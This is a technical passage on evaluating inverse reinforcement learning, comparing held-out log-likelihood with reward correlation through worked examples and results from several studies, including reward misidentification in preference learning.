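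Every table of log-likelihoods should include the score for uniform guessing. With K available actions this is −log K, or −1.61 nats for five actions. If the number of available actions varies, the baseline is the average of −log K over the scored decisions. The Arctic ships have seven actions, which would give −1.95, but coastlines block some, so the baseline is −1.90. The linear reward is 0.14 nats better than this baseline, and AIRL is 0.41 better.

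Uniform guessing can be too weak a baseline. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, fitted models to 47 people playing a driving game with five actions. The players left their speed and lane unchanged in 79% of the held-out decisions. A model that ignored the traffic and always predicted the reported action frequencies would score about −0.77. The best reward-learning method scored −1.51, better than uniform guessing but far worse than this frequency baseline. Both baselines take very little computation.

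### A reward has no likelihood of its own

A reward assigns values to states or actions, so researchers need a behaviour model to calculate how likely the demonstrations are under that reward. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) treats maximum-likelihood IRL as two nested problems. The inner problem finds the behaviour model, which is the soft-optimal policy for a given reward, and the outer problem adjusts the reward to make the demonstrations more likely under that policy.

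A reward's score depends on the behaviour model used to compute it. *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin, 2012) uses a Boltzmann policy, which makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(Q*(s, a)/η), where Q* is the return from taking the action and then behaving optimally, and η is a temperature. The soft-optimal policy instead uses soft values, which are higher where the agent will have more good options later.

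In the first section's example of three equally good routes, the log-likelihood of a driver taking the early-splitting route is log ½ = −0.69 nats under the Boltzmann policy and log ⅓ = −1.10 nats under the soft-optimal policy. A comparison that used a different behaviour model for each method could show this gap even if the methods had learned identical rewards.

### Which policy to score

With adversarial methods such as AIRL, researchers can score either the policy trained alongside the reward or the soft-optimal policy computed afterwards from the frozen reward. In theory the two are the same. *Demonstration-efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2020) explains that at AIRL's optimum, the learned function equals the log-probabilities of the optimal policy. Real training runs can end far from that optimum, so the two policies may differ in practice.

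Kim and colleagues' results show how poorly a jointly trained policy can score. The policy from standard AIRL had a log-likelihood of −15.67 nats per decision on a road-crossing game with 52 players and −4.42 on the driving game, while uniform guessing scores −1.61 on both. Yet the policy's most probable action matched the player's choice 55% of the time in the first game and 63% in the second, so the policy was evidently far too confident. To average −15.67 on the road-crossing game, it must have lost more than 30 nats on an average miss, which corresponds to giving the player's action a probability of around 10⁻¹⁵.

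These scores provide little information about the reward. Kim and colleagues' method, SC-AIRL, trains several policies on one shared reward, each looking a different number of steps ahead, and then mixes them. It scored −1.58 and −1.51 on the two games. But its rewards correlated at about 0.75 and 0.86 with those from standard AIRL, not far below the range of about 0.80 to 0.88 between repeated runs of a single method. Fairly similar rewards therefore came with policies whose scores differed by 14 nats per decision on the first game.

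An ablation on the driving game isolates the effect of the policy by keeping the reward the same. In two training runs, one of SC-AIRL's four policies scored −2.66 and −2.69 on its own. An equal mixture of all four scored −1.59 and −1.53, and learned mixing weights improved this to −1.50 and −1.44. Mixing helps because an equal mixture gives each action at least a quarter of the probability that any one policy gives it, so on any decision it is at most log 4 = 1.39 nats worse than the best of the four.

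The training objective can also improve a policy's likelihood without improving the reward. PEMIRL infers a hidden context for each vessel, and its original implementation had the best likelihood of any reward-learning method in the Arctic study, at −1.29. That implementation's objective includes a term that trains the policy to imitate the demonstrations directly, and Vaidheeswaran and colleagues warn against crediting the score to the hidden context.

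To show that a learned reward explains behaviour, researchers need to freeze the reward, compute its soft-optimal policy, and measure the likelihood of the demonstrations under that policy. The likelihood under the jointly trained policy measures only how well the whole method imitates. Researchers should report both, because a large gap means either that training did not converge or that the policy learned something the reward does not contain. In environments too large for exact planning, they will have to train a new policy on the frozen reward, using several random seeds because a poor optimiser can make a good reward look bad.

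This distinction may affect the Arctic study's main comparison. The linear reward's likelihood comes from planning with that reward. AIRL's likelihood probably comes from the policy trained jointly with its reward, so part of the 30% improvement could be due to policy training rather than the more flexible reward.

### The same planner and a fitted temperature

Once the rewards are frozen, the same code should compute a policy from each one, with the same discount factor, horizon and action mask. The mask gives impossible actions zero probability, which can change the score substantially. In a coastal cell where only three of seven moves are possible, a uniform policy has a log-likelihood of −1.10 per move with the mask and −1.95 without it.

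The planning horizon matters because potential shaping adds a term to the return that depends on the last state of a trajectory. A planner that stops after a few steps and ignores later value can therefore give different policies for two equivalent rewards.

Each reward also needs its own inverse temperature, β, because many methods leave the scale of the reward arbitrary and a badly chosen scale can make a good reward predict poorly. Researchers should replace r with βr, recompute the soft-optimal policy for a range of β values, and keep the value with the highest likelihood on validation data, fixing it before they score the test set. Each method should use one β for all demonstrators unless every method is allowed to fit a separate β for each.

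This is the same calculation as fitting a linear reward in the first section, with the learned reward as the only feature. With deterministic transitions and no discounting, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to β is

demonstrated return − predicted return

where both returns use the learned reward. The best β is therefore the one at which the model earns as much learned reward as the demonstrators did. The log-likelihood is concave in β in this case, so a simple search will find the best value. If the best value is at the edge of the range, the range was too narrow. If it is close to zero, the reward adds almost nothing to the predictions. Policies learned by direct imitation can be overconfident too, so they should get a fitted temperature as well.

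Methods that output only a single best action need a probability floor, because one mismatch would otherwise give a score of minus infinity. The usual remedy is to mix the policy with uniform guessing over the K available actions:

π′(a | s) = (1 − ε) π(a | s) + ε/K

The choice of ε can largely determine the score. Suppose a deterministic policy chooses among five actions and picks the demonstrated one 90% of the time. It scores −0.46 nats with ε = 0.125, −0.63 with ε = 0.01 and −1.54 with ε = 0.000001, which is barely better than chance. Researchers should choose ε on the validation data or declare it in advance, and publish it with the scores.

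### Choosing and averaging the scored decisions

Every method should be scored on the same decisions. In the Arctic study, the methods with a hidden context needed three voyages from each test vessel to infer that context, so Vaidheeswaran and colleagues removed those voyages from the scoring for every method. They kept only decisions that all the models had scored, which left 62,127 of 70,995.

Decisions with only one possible action are best counted separately. Every model predicts them perfectly, so including them in the average shrinks the differences between methods. The commuter in the first section makes three moves but has a choice only in the first, so a score of −0.50 nats per choice becomes −0.17 per move.

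How researchers split the data determines what they can claim. The Arctic study puts each vessel in only one of the training, validation and test sets, so its test scores measure prediction for unfamiliar ships. A second test set covers later months, mostly for vessels in the training set, and measures prediction for familiar ships in new conditions. Kim and colleagues fit a model to each player and hold out whole game maps or traffic scenarios, so their results support claims about how a known person will behave in a new situation, but not about new people.

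Splitting individual decisions at random is the weakest design, because neighbouring decisions in a trajectory are similar. Kim and colleagues used such a split only to choose how long to train the mixing weights. The best average score on it was about −1.35, compared with −1.58 on the held-out maps. The policies had already trained on the episodes containing the withheld decisions, which probably explains some of the difference.

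Researchers should report two averages, one that weights every decision equally and one that weights every demonstrator equally. The per-decision average can mostly reflect a few demonstrators with long records, while the per-demonstrator average can be sensitive to a single unusual one. In the Arctic study, AIRL's advantage over the linear reward was 30% per decision but 51% per vessel. One vessel, which scored −5.04 with the linear reward and −1.51 with AIRL, accounts for about a fifth of the per-vessel gap. The advantage does not depend on that vessel, though, because AIRL did better on 36 of the 41 test vessels.

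Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole demonstrators, as Kim and colleagues do, because decisions by the same person are not independent.

### A case where likelihood and value agreed

In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) compared likelihood with a measure based on the true reward. They found that the maximum-entropy IRL algorithms Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008 and 2010 only approximate the expected feature counts, and developed an exact algorithm. They tested all three on FrozenLake, a grid of 16 squares where the agent can slip, with 50 demonstrated paths.

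Their second measure, inverse learning error, compares the best policy for the true reward with the best policy for the learned reward. It adds up the differences in true value over all starting states, so lower is better. The table gives averages over 50 repeats with 90% confidence intervals.

| Algorithm | Log-likelihood | Inverse learning error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | −133 ± 8 | 55.2 ± 18.3 |
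| 2008 approximation | −336 ± 31 | 634.0 ± 0.0 |
| 2010 approximation | −365 ± 33 | 596.7 ± 3.9 |

The exact algorithm performs clearly best on both measures. The two measures rank the approximations in opposite orders, but the approximations' log-likelihoods are too close to separate, so this isn't a real disagreement. Snoswell and colleagues define the log-likelihood as an average per trajectory and include the probabilities of the random transitions, so these values are not comparable with the per-decision scores above. The transition term is the same for all three algorithms and does not affect the differences between them.

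The result shows that a serious computational error can damage both the fit and the reward, and that likelihood can reveal it. It is much weaker evidence that likelihood can rank rewards in general. All three algorithms had the same features, reward class and underlying model, so none had much opportunity to fit well for the wrong reasons. Snoswell and colleagues also computed the likelihood on the training demonstrations, which is what their algorithm maximises. On a road network in Porto with nearly 300,000 states, their algorithm predicted held-out taxi routes better than the 2008 version. However, no one knows the drivers' true reward, so that experiment cannot show whether the two measures still agree.

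Two runs can match the expert's actions equally often and earn very different returns. In a sailing task in Ratia and colleagues' study, two runs matched the expert's action in exactly 93.91% of states, but one earned a true return of −11.76, the same as the expert, and the other earned −416.44. Most of the lost return in the weaker runs came from a small number of moves straight into the wind, which the true reward penalises extremely heavily. Likelihood also averages over individual choices, so it can hide a rare mistake that greatly reduces the return.

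### Why a policy with no reward can fit better

Behavioural cloning achieved a higher likelihood than every reward-learning method on both of Kim and colleagues' games. It scored −0.95 on the crossing game and −0.62 on the driving game, compared with −1.58 and −1.51 for SC-AIRL, and it did better for all 52 players in the crossing game. Reward-free models also fitted best in the Arctic study.

This is expected, because an IRL method can produce only policies that are soft-optimal for some reward in its reward class, while behavioural cloning can use any policy its network can represent. People may also plan in ways the behaviour model doesn't allow. An IRL method also has to solve a planning problem, and any error in the solution lowers its score.

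Giving the IRL method a more flexible reward removes the first disadvantage but can leave the reward meaningless. As the first section noted, a policy's own log-probabilities are a "reward" that fits its behaviour perfectly. A policy trained by behavioural cloning could therefore be turned into a reward with exactly the same likelihood. On the crossing game, this reward would have beaten every IRL method that Kim and colleagues tested, even though cloning infers nothing about what the players wanted. The reward also makes the soft value of every state zero under any transition rule, so the policy would stay the same if the environment changed. A driver with this reward would still try to take the motorway on 80% of mornings after it began to lead somewhere else.

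For this reason, fit alone cannot rank rewards. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) give a practical example in *IR³*. They start with a language model and a version of it trained further to score well on a known reward model. They treat the second version as the expert and try to recover its reward from its responses. Their method, contrastive IRL, trains a reward network to pick out the expert's response when it is mixed with four from the original model. They then train a new policy on the recovered reward.

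One baseline, direct preference optimisation (DPO), treats the expert's responses as preferred to the original model's and adjusts the policy directly. The table shows each policy's divergence from the expert, its average score on the known reward model, and how often a judge preferred its responses to the expert's.

| Policy | Divergence from expert | True reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0458 | 2.15 | 18.2% |
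| Imitation learning | 0.0442 | 3.78 | 38.5% |
| Contrastive IRL | 0.024 | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| DPO | 0.018 | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| Expert | 0 | 4.55 | 50.0% |

DPO came closest to the expert, which Beigi and colleagues expected because it optimises the policy without first learning a reward. But its implicit reward is tied to the policy's own log-probabilities, whereas contrastive IRL produces a separate reward network that researchers can examine and compare with the true reward. Choosing between the two by policy fit would favour DPO, even though the purpose of an IRL study is to recover an explicit reward.

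The gap between 0.018 and 0.024 is also uncertain. Elsewhere, the study reports margins of ±0.02 to ±0.04 for similar contrastive IRL divergences, and its appendix lists both 0.021 and 0.21 for the same configuration. The divergence also differs from held-out likelihood because it averages over the learned policy's responses rather than the expert's. If an expert gave two answers equally often and a policy always gave the first, this divergence would be only 0.69 nats, but the policy's held-out log-likelihood would be minus infinity.

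In the table, the model trained by imitation learning diverges from the expert almost as much as the original model does, yet it closes 68% of the gap in true reward between the original model and the expert.

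## Why the two measures can rank methods in opposite orders

Held-out log-likelihood depends on the planner and behaviour model as well as the reward, while reward correlation depends on which states or transitions the researchers choose. An error can therefore lower one measure without affecting the other, so the two measures can rank the same methods in opposite orders. Causes include a wrongly scaled reward, which is easy to fix, and demonstrations that contain no information about some of the states.

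### A reward on the wrong scale

The simplest reversal uses the three-option example from the section on features, where the true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Suppose one method learns 5, 0 and 0, while the one-feature model learns 0.62, 0.62 and 0 as before.

| Learned reward for A, B, C | Reward correlation | Log-likelihood | Log-likelihood after fitting the inverse temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 0, 0 | 1.0 | −2.13 | −0.975 |
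| 0.62, 0.62, 0 | 0.5 | −1.06 | −1.06 |
| 0, 0, 0 (uniform guessing) | undefined | −1.10 | −1.10 |

The reward of 5, 0, 0 is the true reward multiplied by five, so the two correlate perfectly. But its soft-optimal policy picks option A 98.7% of the time, while the person picks it only 57.6% of the time. Each choice of B or C lowers the log-likelihood by about 5 nats, and those choices make up 42% of the data. The one-feature model gives A and B the same probability, but its probabilities are moderate, so its likelihood is much higher.

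Unlike correlation, log-likelihood depends on the scale of the reward. In this example, a reward with exactly the right shape has a lower log-likelihood than the one-feature model if its scale is more than about 1.9 times the correct one, or less than about a sixth of it.

A scale error typically shows up as a high correlation alongside a log-likelihood near or below that of uniform guessing. The predicted probabilities will also be much more extreme, or much flatter, than the demonstrators' actual choice frequencies. To test for this error, researchers can fit one inverse temperature per method on validation data, as the previous section describes. Here the best value for the first reward is 0.2, which raises its log-likelihood to −0.975 and puts it ahead on both measures. The inverse temperature must stay positive, because a negative value could give a reward of −1, 0, 0 the same log-likelihood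 despite its correlation of −1.

If the ranking is still reversed after this step, scale is not the explanation.

### A wrong model of how people choose

Suppose a person can take a nearby reward of 1 or a distant reward of 3, but is short-sighted and takes the nearby one 90% of the time. A method that assumes soft-optimal choices will infer that the nearby reward is larger by log 9, or 2.20. This reverses the true order, so the correlation between the learned and true rewards is −1. Yet the learned reward predicts the person's choices as well as any model could, with an average log-likelihood of −0.33 per choice. The true reward scores −1.93 under the same behaviour model, and fitting an inverse temperature could raise that to at most −0.69, the score for uniform guessing.

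When the demonstrators are simulated, researchers can test the behaviour model by scoring the true reward on the held-out demonstrations as if it were another method. If the behaviour model is correct, no other reward can score higher than the true one on average. A learned reward that clearly does so must be compensating for an error in the behaviour model.

*Human irrationality* (2021) describes a similar case in a gridworld, where a short-sighted agent heads for the only reward it can see. The study compared inference that uses the correct model of each bias with inference that always assumes noisily rational choices. The harm from using the wrong model was much larger than the differences between the biases.

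Researchers can also be wrong about which options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) analyses a robot that misjudges what its human teacher could have done. In the most extreme case, the teacher's feedback is the worst, under the true reward, of the options the robot thinks were available, so the robot's beliefs move strongly towards the opposite reward. Similarly, if a driving study used a map that omitted road closures, a driver who took the best open road could appear to have chosen a bad one.

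#### People who teach and people who just act

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) found signs of a reversal in human data. They used an earlier experiment in which 60 participants, recruited online through Mechanical Turk, moved through grids with a goal worth 10 points and tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), so there were eight possible reward functions.

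One group earned points only for their own moves. The other group knew that a learner would see their demonstration and received the learner's points as a bonus. This gave them a reason to teach, and they were more likely to visit several safe colours or loop over safe tiles.

Milli and Dragan compared two programs that infer which of the eight rewards a participant had. The literal interpreter assumes that people noisily pursue points. The pedagogic interpreter assumes that people also value increasing the probability that the literal interpreter assigns to the true reward. They scored each program by how often it identified the right reward.

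They proved that a pedagogic interpreter with a literal person can never do better than a literal interpreter with a teaching person. The proof assumes that each interpreter responds optimally to its own model of people, and that people who teach do at least as well with the literal interpreter as people who don't. The human data agreed with this result. But the literal interpreter also inferred the reward slightly better from participants who were trying to teach, even though the pedagogic model predicted those participants' moves more accurately. The difference in inference was not statistically significant.

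Part of the reason may be that people vary. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this split, the pedagogic interpreter's accuracy fell to 90%, still above the literal interpreter's. Other, unidentified differences between the model and real people must explain the rest. An equal mixture of the two models fitted the teaching group far better than either model alone, but giving this mixture to the pedagogic interpreter did not improve its inferences.

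#### Predictive and inferential likelihood

Milli and Dragan also prove that one model can be better than another at predicting behaviour but worse at inferring the reward. Their example has two possible rewards, θ₁ and θ₂, three possible behaviours, and nine observations for which the true reward is known.

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations under θ₁ | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Observations under θ₂ | 0 | 2 | 4 |
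| Model 1, probability under θ₁ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 1, probability under θ₂ | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model 2, probability under θ₁ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 2, probability under θ₂ | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The predictive likelihood is the probability of the observed behaviours given the true rewards. For Model 1 it is

(2/3)⁶ (1/3)³ ≈ 0.0033

and for Model 2 it is

(2/3)⁴ (1/3)⁵ ≈ 0.0008

so Model 1 predicts four times better.

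The inferential likelihood is the probability of the true rewards given the observed behaviours, which comes from Bayes' rule with each reward equally likely beforehand. Both models imply that x₁ can only come from θ₁ and x₃ only from θ₂, so those six observations each contribute a factor of 1. Only the three observations of x₂ are ambiguous. Under Model 1, x₂ is equally likely to come from either reward, which gives

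(1/2)³ = 1/8 = 0.125

Under Model 2, x₂ has a probability of 1/3 of coming from θ₁ and 2/3 of coming from θ₂. One of the three observations came from θ₁ and two came from θ₂, so the inferential likelihood is

(1/3) (2/3)² = 4/27 ≈ 0.148

Model 2 is therefore better at inference. (The paper prints the last exponent as 3, which appears to be a misprint. It would give 0.099, and the claim would fail.)

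The two measures rank the models in opposite orders in this example only because the prior is wrong. Model 1 matches the observed frequencies exactly, but the prior gives the two rewards equal probability, although θ₂ produced six of the nine observations. Model 2's error happens to compensate for this. With prior probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, the inferential likelihoods become 0.148 for Model 1 and 0.128 for Model 2, so Model 1 scores higher on both measures.

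If neither model is perfect, though, the order can reverse even with the right prior. Suppose two kinds of driver are equally common. One kind takes the motorway on 80% of mornings and the other on 20%, and both turn on the radio on 90% of mornings. A model with the correct radio probability but a 50% chance of the motorway for every driver scores −1.02 nats per morning and cannot distinguish the two kinds. A model with the correct route probabilities but a 10% chance of the radio scores only −2.58, but it identifies the kind of driver correctly 80% of the time from a single morning, because the radio error is the same for both kinds and cancels in Bayes' rule.

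Inferential likelihood measures accuracy about the reward, but unlike reward correlation, it depends only on the probability given to the exact true reward, so a model gets no credit for favouring a similar one. Milli and Dragan's results show that a model can predict behaviour better but recover the reward less accurately. They don't show how often a ranking by prediction would be the reverse of a ranking by reward correlation.

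#### How much a small error matters

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that even a very mild error in the behaviour model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves a similar worst-case result but gives a more optimistic view of practice.

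Both of their main theorems use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log-likelihood lost when one distribution is used to predict data drawn from another. The pessimistic theorem shows that for any task with continuous actions, any assumed behaviour model and any set of demonstrations, there is a possible demonstrator whose true reward is far from the inferred one. This demonstrator is arbitrarily close to the assumed model in every state, and the observed actions are the ones they are most likely to take. The squared error in the reward parameters still exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two allowed parameter settings.

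The proof changes the demonstrator's probabilities only at the exact actions in the data, and Hong and colleagues argue that real people are unlikely to behave this way. Their optimistic theorem rules out such cases by assuming that the log-probability of each action is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters. Under this assumption,

expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

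where c is the minimum curvature of the log-probabilities, and the average is over states that the demonstrator visits. With c = 0.16 and a divergence of 0.01 nats, the squared error is at most 0.125. When choices are nearly deterministic, c is small and the bound is much weaker.

The assumption roughly means that raising the reward of an option never makes a person less likely to choose it. Hong and colleagues show that it fails in a simple navigation task but holds for many natural biases. In gridworlds and a lunar-landing game, with both simulated biases and human demonstrations, small errors in the behaviour model did not cause large errors in the inferred reward.

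The two papers are compatible because one studies what can go wrong and the other studies what usually goes wrong. Skalse and Abate's work on partial identifiability also cites an empirical study in which wrong behaviour models caused large reward errors, but more accurate models reduced them. For a comparison of IRL methods, the optimistic theorem is useful only if the researchers have some evidence that their behaviour model is close to correct. In a simulation, the score of the true reward provides that evidence.

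### A planner that does the reward's work

If researchers don't know how people choose, they could try to learn both the reward and a model of people's behaviour from the same demonstrations. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this with simulated agents on 14 × 14 grids, where seven squares had non-zero rewards. A neural network modelled the agent's planner, and the methods differed in how they trained it.

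The table gives results for an optimal demonstrator. Accuracy is how often the learned planner and reward together predicted the demonstrator's moves after the walls changed. The last column shows the true reward an optimal planner earned using only the learned reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Method | Prediction accuracy | True reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Planner and reward trained together from scratch | 72.4% | 2.6% |
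| Same, but starting from a planner that imitates an optimal agent | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Planner trained to imitate an optimal agent, then fixed | 61.3% | 87.3% |
| Exact soft planner instead of a network | 25.7% | 98.1% |

The exact planner learned the best reward but predicted worst, while the method that predicted best learned an almost worthless reward. The exact planner's low accuracy may be partly due to the scale of its reward, because a small reward makes a soft planner's choices nearly random.

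Training from scratch fails because the planner can encode information that should be in the reward. Shah and colleagues restate a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that no amount of data can identify the reward if the planner can be any function. A planner that ignores its reward input and outputs the observed policy fits the data perfectly whatever the reward is. A planner that minimises reward also fits perfectly if the learned reward is the true one with its sign reversed.

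Methods that differ little in prediction can differ greatly in the reward they earn. When the demonstrator was noisily rational, a method that assumed noisy rationality predicted 60.5% of moves and earned 90.7% of the maximum reward. A method that assumed perfect optimality predicted 56.7% of moves but earned only 8.5% of the maximum reward.

A method with this problem predicts well with its own planner and badly with a standard one. Using the same planner to compute a policy from each frozen reward, as the previous section recommends, will reveal it.

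### Features that track the reward only in the data

A reward can also predict well because it uses a feature that happened to correlate with the true reward during data collection. Suppose option A in the three-option example always carried a red sticker, and a method learns a reward of 1 for the sticker and 0 for everything else. It predicts held-out choices well, with a log-likelihood of −0.975 nats, and its correlation over the three options is 1. If someone moves the sticker to option C, the log-likelihood falls to −1.34 and the correlation to −0.5. Testing on held-out data from the original source cannot detect the mistake, because the sticker is on option A there too.

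Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this problem with preferences instead of demonstrations. A reward network learned from pairs of trajectories with a label showing which one had the higher true return. The assumed probability of preferring trajectory B to trajectory A was

exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

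where r is the total learned reward of each trajectory. Tien and colleagues then trained a policy on the learned reward and measured its true return.

In the Reacher task, a two-jointed arm has to move its tip to a target. The true reward penalises distance from the target and large actions. The table shows the results as the number of training pairs grew.

| Reward used to train the policy | Accuracy on test pairs | True return of the policy |
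|---|---|---|
| Learned from 780 pairs | 0.939 | −13.3 |
| Learned from 7,140 pairs | 0.962 | −11.9 |
| Learned from 52,326 pairs | 0.966 | −42.7 |
| True reward | – | −5.6 |

The most accurate reward led to by far the worst policy. The arm folded up and spun as fast as it could, reaching the target in only 10% of trials, compared with 83% under the policy trained on the true reward. The spinning policy earned much more learned reward than the good policy (45.0 against 3.4), so a failure of policy training can't explain this result.

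The error arose because high angular velocity was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data. None of the recorded trajectories contained such fast spinning, so the error did not lower the score on the test pairs.

Tien and colleagues then removed the distractors, inputs that do not affect the true reward, such as joint angles and angular velocities. In Reacher, removing them all greatly improved the policy, and performance worsened almost linearly with the number left in. Removal generally helped in other tasks too, but not when a robot had to feed a person with a spoon. In that task, the misleading input was the signed distance between the spoon and the mouth, and the true reward uses the absolute value of that distance. Most trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to favor ever lower signed values, and the robot moved the spoon past the mouth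 and behind the person's head. Fixing this error would require training data that includes approaches from behind, rather than better feature selection.

#### How far the result applies to demonstrations

Unlike preferences, demonstrations offer some protection against this failure. A preference compares two recorded trajectories, so if no recording contains fast spinning, the learned reward for it doesn't affect how well the model fits the preferences. In maximum-entropy IRL, if the weight on angular velocity were too high, the predicted policy would spin faster than the demonstrators do, and the next gradient step would lower the weight. A method that plans accurately should therefore correct the Reacher error in the training environment.

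The protection is weaker for methods that approximate planning with a limited sample of trajectories. It disappears if a feature tracks the reward along every trajectory possible in the training environment, as the sticker does.

Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) argue in *Masked IRL* that maximum-entropy IRL overfits to irrelevant parts of the state when it has few demonstrations. Their demonstrations come from a robot arm that hands over a coffee mug. The state is 19 numbers giving the positions and rotations of the arm's tip, a table, a laptop and a person, and only some of these numbers matter for any given preference.

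Their remedy uses a language model to identify which parts of the state are irrelevant to an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". During training, they add random noise to one irrelevant number at a time and penalise any resulting change in the reward. The method outperformed earlier language-conditioned methods by up to 15% and needed up to 4.7 times less data. This supports the view that irrelevant features are a problem for demonstrations too. However, the language model also clarified ambiguous instructions, which may account for some of the gain.

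Researchers can also use the penalty to test any learned reward. They can vary a feature that should not matter, hold the others fixed, and measure how much the reward changes. They can also retrain without the suspect feature. If the log-likelihood barely changes but the reward correlation rises, the feature was misleading.

When demonstrations come from several environments, another test is to fit a separate reward to the demonstrations from each one. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) warns that the usual practice of pooling all the demonstrations can let the learned reward absorb spurious correlations. A weight that changes a lot between environments is suspect, unless the demonstrators in those environments have different preferences.

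### States that did not affect the demonstrated choices

The rewards of states that had no influence on the demonstrators' choices affect reward correlation but not likelihood. Researchers determine how much they affect it when they choose the coverage distribution.

Suppose the three-option example has a fourth option, D, with a true reward of −2, and the person never had the chance to pick it. One method learns the other three rewards perfectly but gives D a reward of 2. The one-feature model happens to give D the correct reward.

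| Learned reward for A, B, C, D | Log-likelihood | Correlation without D | Correlation with D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 2 | −0.975 | 1.0 | −0.62 |
| 0.62, 0.62, 0, −2 | −1.06 | 0.5 | 0.95 |

Including D reverses the ranking by correlation but leaves the log-likelihoods unchanged. Both correlations are valid. D's reward is irrelevant if D will never be available, but the first method's reward is dangerous if a future agent might be offered D.

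Tien and colleagues measured the same kind of reversal with EPIC distance. On the trajectories used for reward learning, a large reward network was closer to the true reward than a small one, with distances of 0.210 and 0.233 (correlations of about 0.91 and 0.89). On the states that an agent visited while training on the learned reward, the large network was farther away, with distances of 0.707 and 0.598 (correlations of about 0.00 and 0.28).

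Noise in the preferences had a similar effect in the feeding task. The reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward on the training distribution (0.136 against 0.165) but further from it on the states visited during policy training (0.164 against 0.130).

Some IRL methods are particularly prone to fitting the demonstrations without learning much about other states. In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained several methods on four demonstrations of a point moving to the centre of a square. A useful reward would rise steadily towards the centre from every direction, but the maximum-entropy methods learned rewards that were high only close to the demonstrated paths. Szot and colleagues note that these rewards are useful for imitating the expert but give an agent little guidance elsewhere. Their alternative updates the reward to make a policy trained on it match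 the expert's actions more closely. That policy explores during training, so the reward has to provide guidance in more of the square.

One symptom is a large gap between the correlations for visited and unvisited states. Another is that repeated runs reach the same likelihood with different rewards, as the commuter's two runs did. Researchers can test for the problem by retraining from several starting points and comparing the learned rewards. Wherever the runs disagree, the demonstrations do not determine the reward. This test does not require the true reward, so it also works with real demonstrators. It can miss the problem if a penalty pulls every run towards the same arbitrary reward.

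### When the measures should agree

Likelihood and correlation should agree on the best reward when five conditions hold:

1. The behaviour model is correct, including its discount factor and transition rule.
2. The reward class contains the true reward, and the demonstrations identify it up to differences that the correlation ignores or canonicalisation removes.
3. The coverage distribution consists of states or transitions whose rewards affected the demonstrated choices.
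4. Each method has a fitted inverse temperature.
5. There are enough demonstrations, and every method has trained to convergence.

Under these conditions, the true reward has the best expected score on both measures, and each method's learned reward approaches the true reward as the amount of data grows.

Recent theory supports this claim for linear rewards. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compare the learned weights with the best-fitting weights in the reward class. They prove that, with enough demonstrations, the KL divergence between the two resulting trajectory distributions equals, up to constant factors,

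Δᵀ H Δ

where Δ is the error in the weights and H is the curvature of the training loss. If transitions are deterministic and the inverse temperature is 1, H is the covariance matrix of the feature counts. For the commuter, a motorway trip has counts of (1, 0) and a street trip has counts of (0, 2). With a motorway probability of 0.8, the formula becomes

0.16 (Δ₁ − 2Δ₂)²

where Δ₁ is the error in the motorway weight and Δ₂ is the error in the street weight. The two equivalent rewards from the first section, with weights of (1.39, 0) and (0, −0.69), differ by 1.39 and 0.69, so the result is zero, as expected.

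Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that the set of undetectable errors does not depend on the weights. Researchers can therefore check the second condition before training by computing H at any weights and looking for directions in which it is zero.

The formula also shows why near-zero curvature matters. If a feature appears in only one trajectory in a thousand, its variance is about 0.001, and an error of 1 in its weight lowers the log-likelihood by less than 0.001 nats per trajectory. The same error could greatly reduce the reward correlation if every state is weighted equally.

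The theory also gives a rough idea of how much data is enough. With a correct model, deterministic transitions and d identifiable weights, the average log-likelihood lost to estimation error approaches d/(2n) nats per trajectory as the number of demonstrations n grows. With 20 weights and 500 demonstrations, this is 0.02 nats. A smaller difference between two methods could easily come from estimation error.

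If the behaviour model or the reward class is wrong, the theorem still describes how quickly a method approaches the best-fitting reward. But that reward may be far from the true one, as in the example of the short-sighted person.

Even when all the conditions on the model and the data hold, the two measures may rank imperfect rewards differently. Suppose a person chooses among four options with true rewards of 2, 2, 0 and −2, and two methods learn imperfect rewards because they stop training early or use reward classes that are too narrow.

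| Learned reward | Log-likelihood after fitting the inverse temperature | Correlation, options weighted equally | Correlation, options weighted by choice frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 0, −2 (true) | −0.927 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2, 2, 0, 0 | −0.950 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 2.5, 1.5, 0, −2 | −1.000 | 0.98 | 0.78 |

The person picks the last option less than 1% of the time, so overvaluing it hardly affects the likelihood. The first two options make up 93% of the choices, so an error in their relative value lowers it more. A correlation that weights all four options equally gives the opposite ranking. Weighting the options by how often the person picks them makes the two measures agree in this example. But it also makes the correlation less sensitive to errors about rare options, which may matter most in a new environment.

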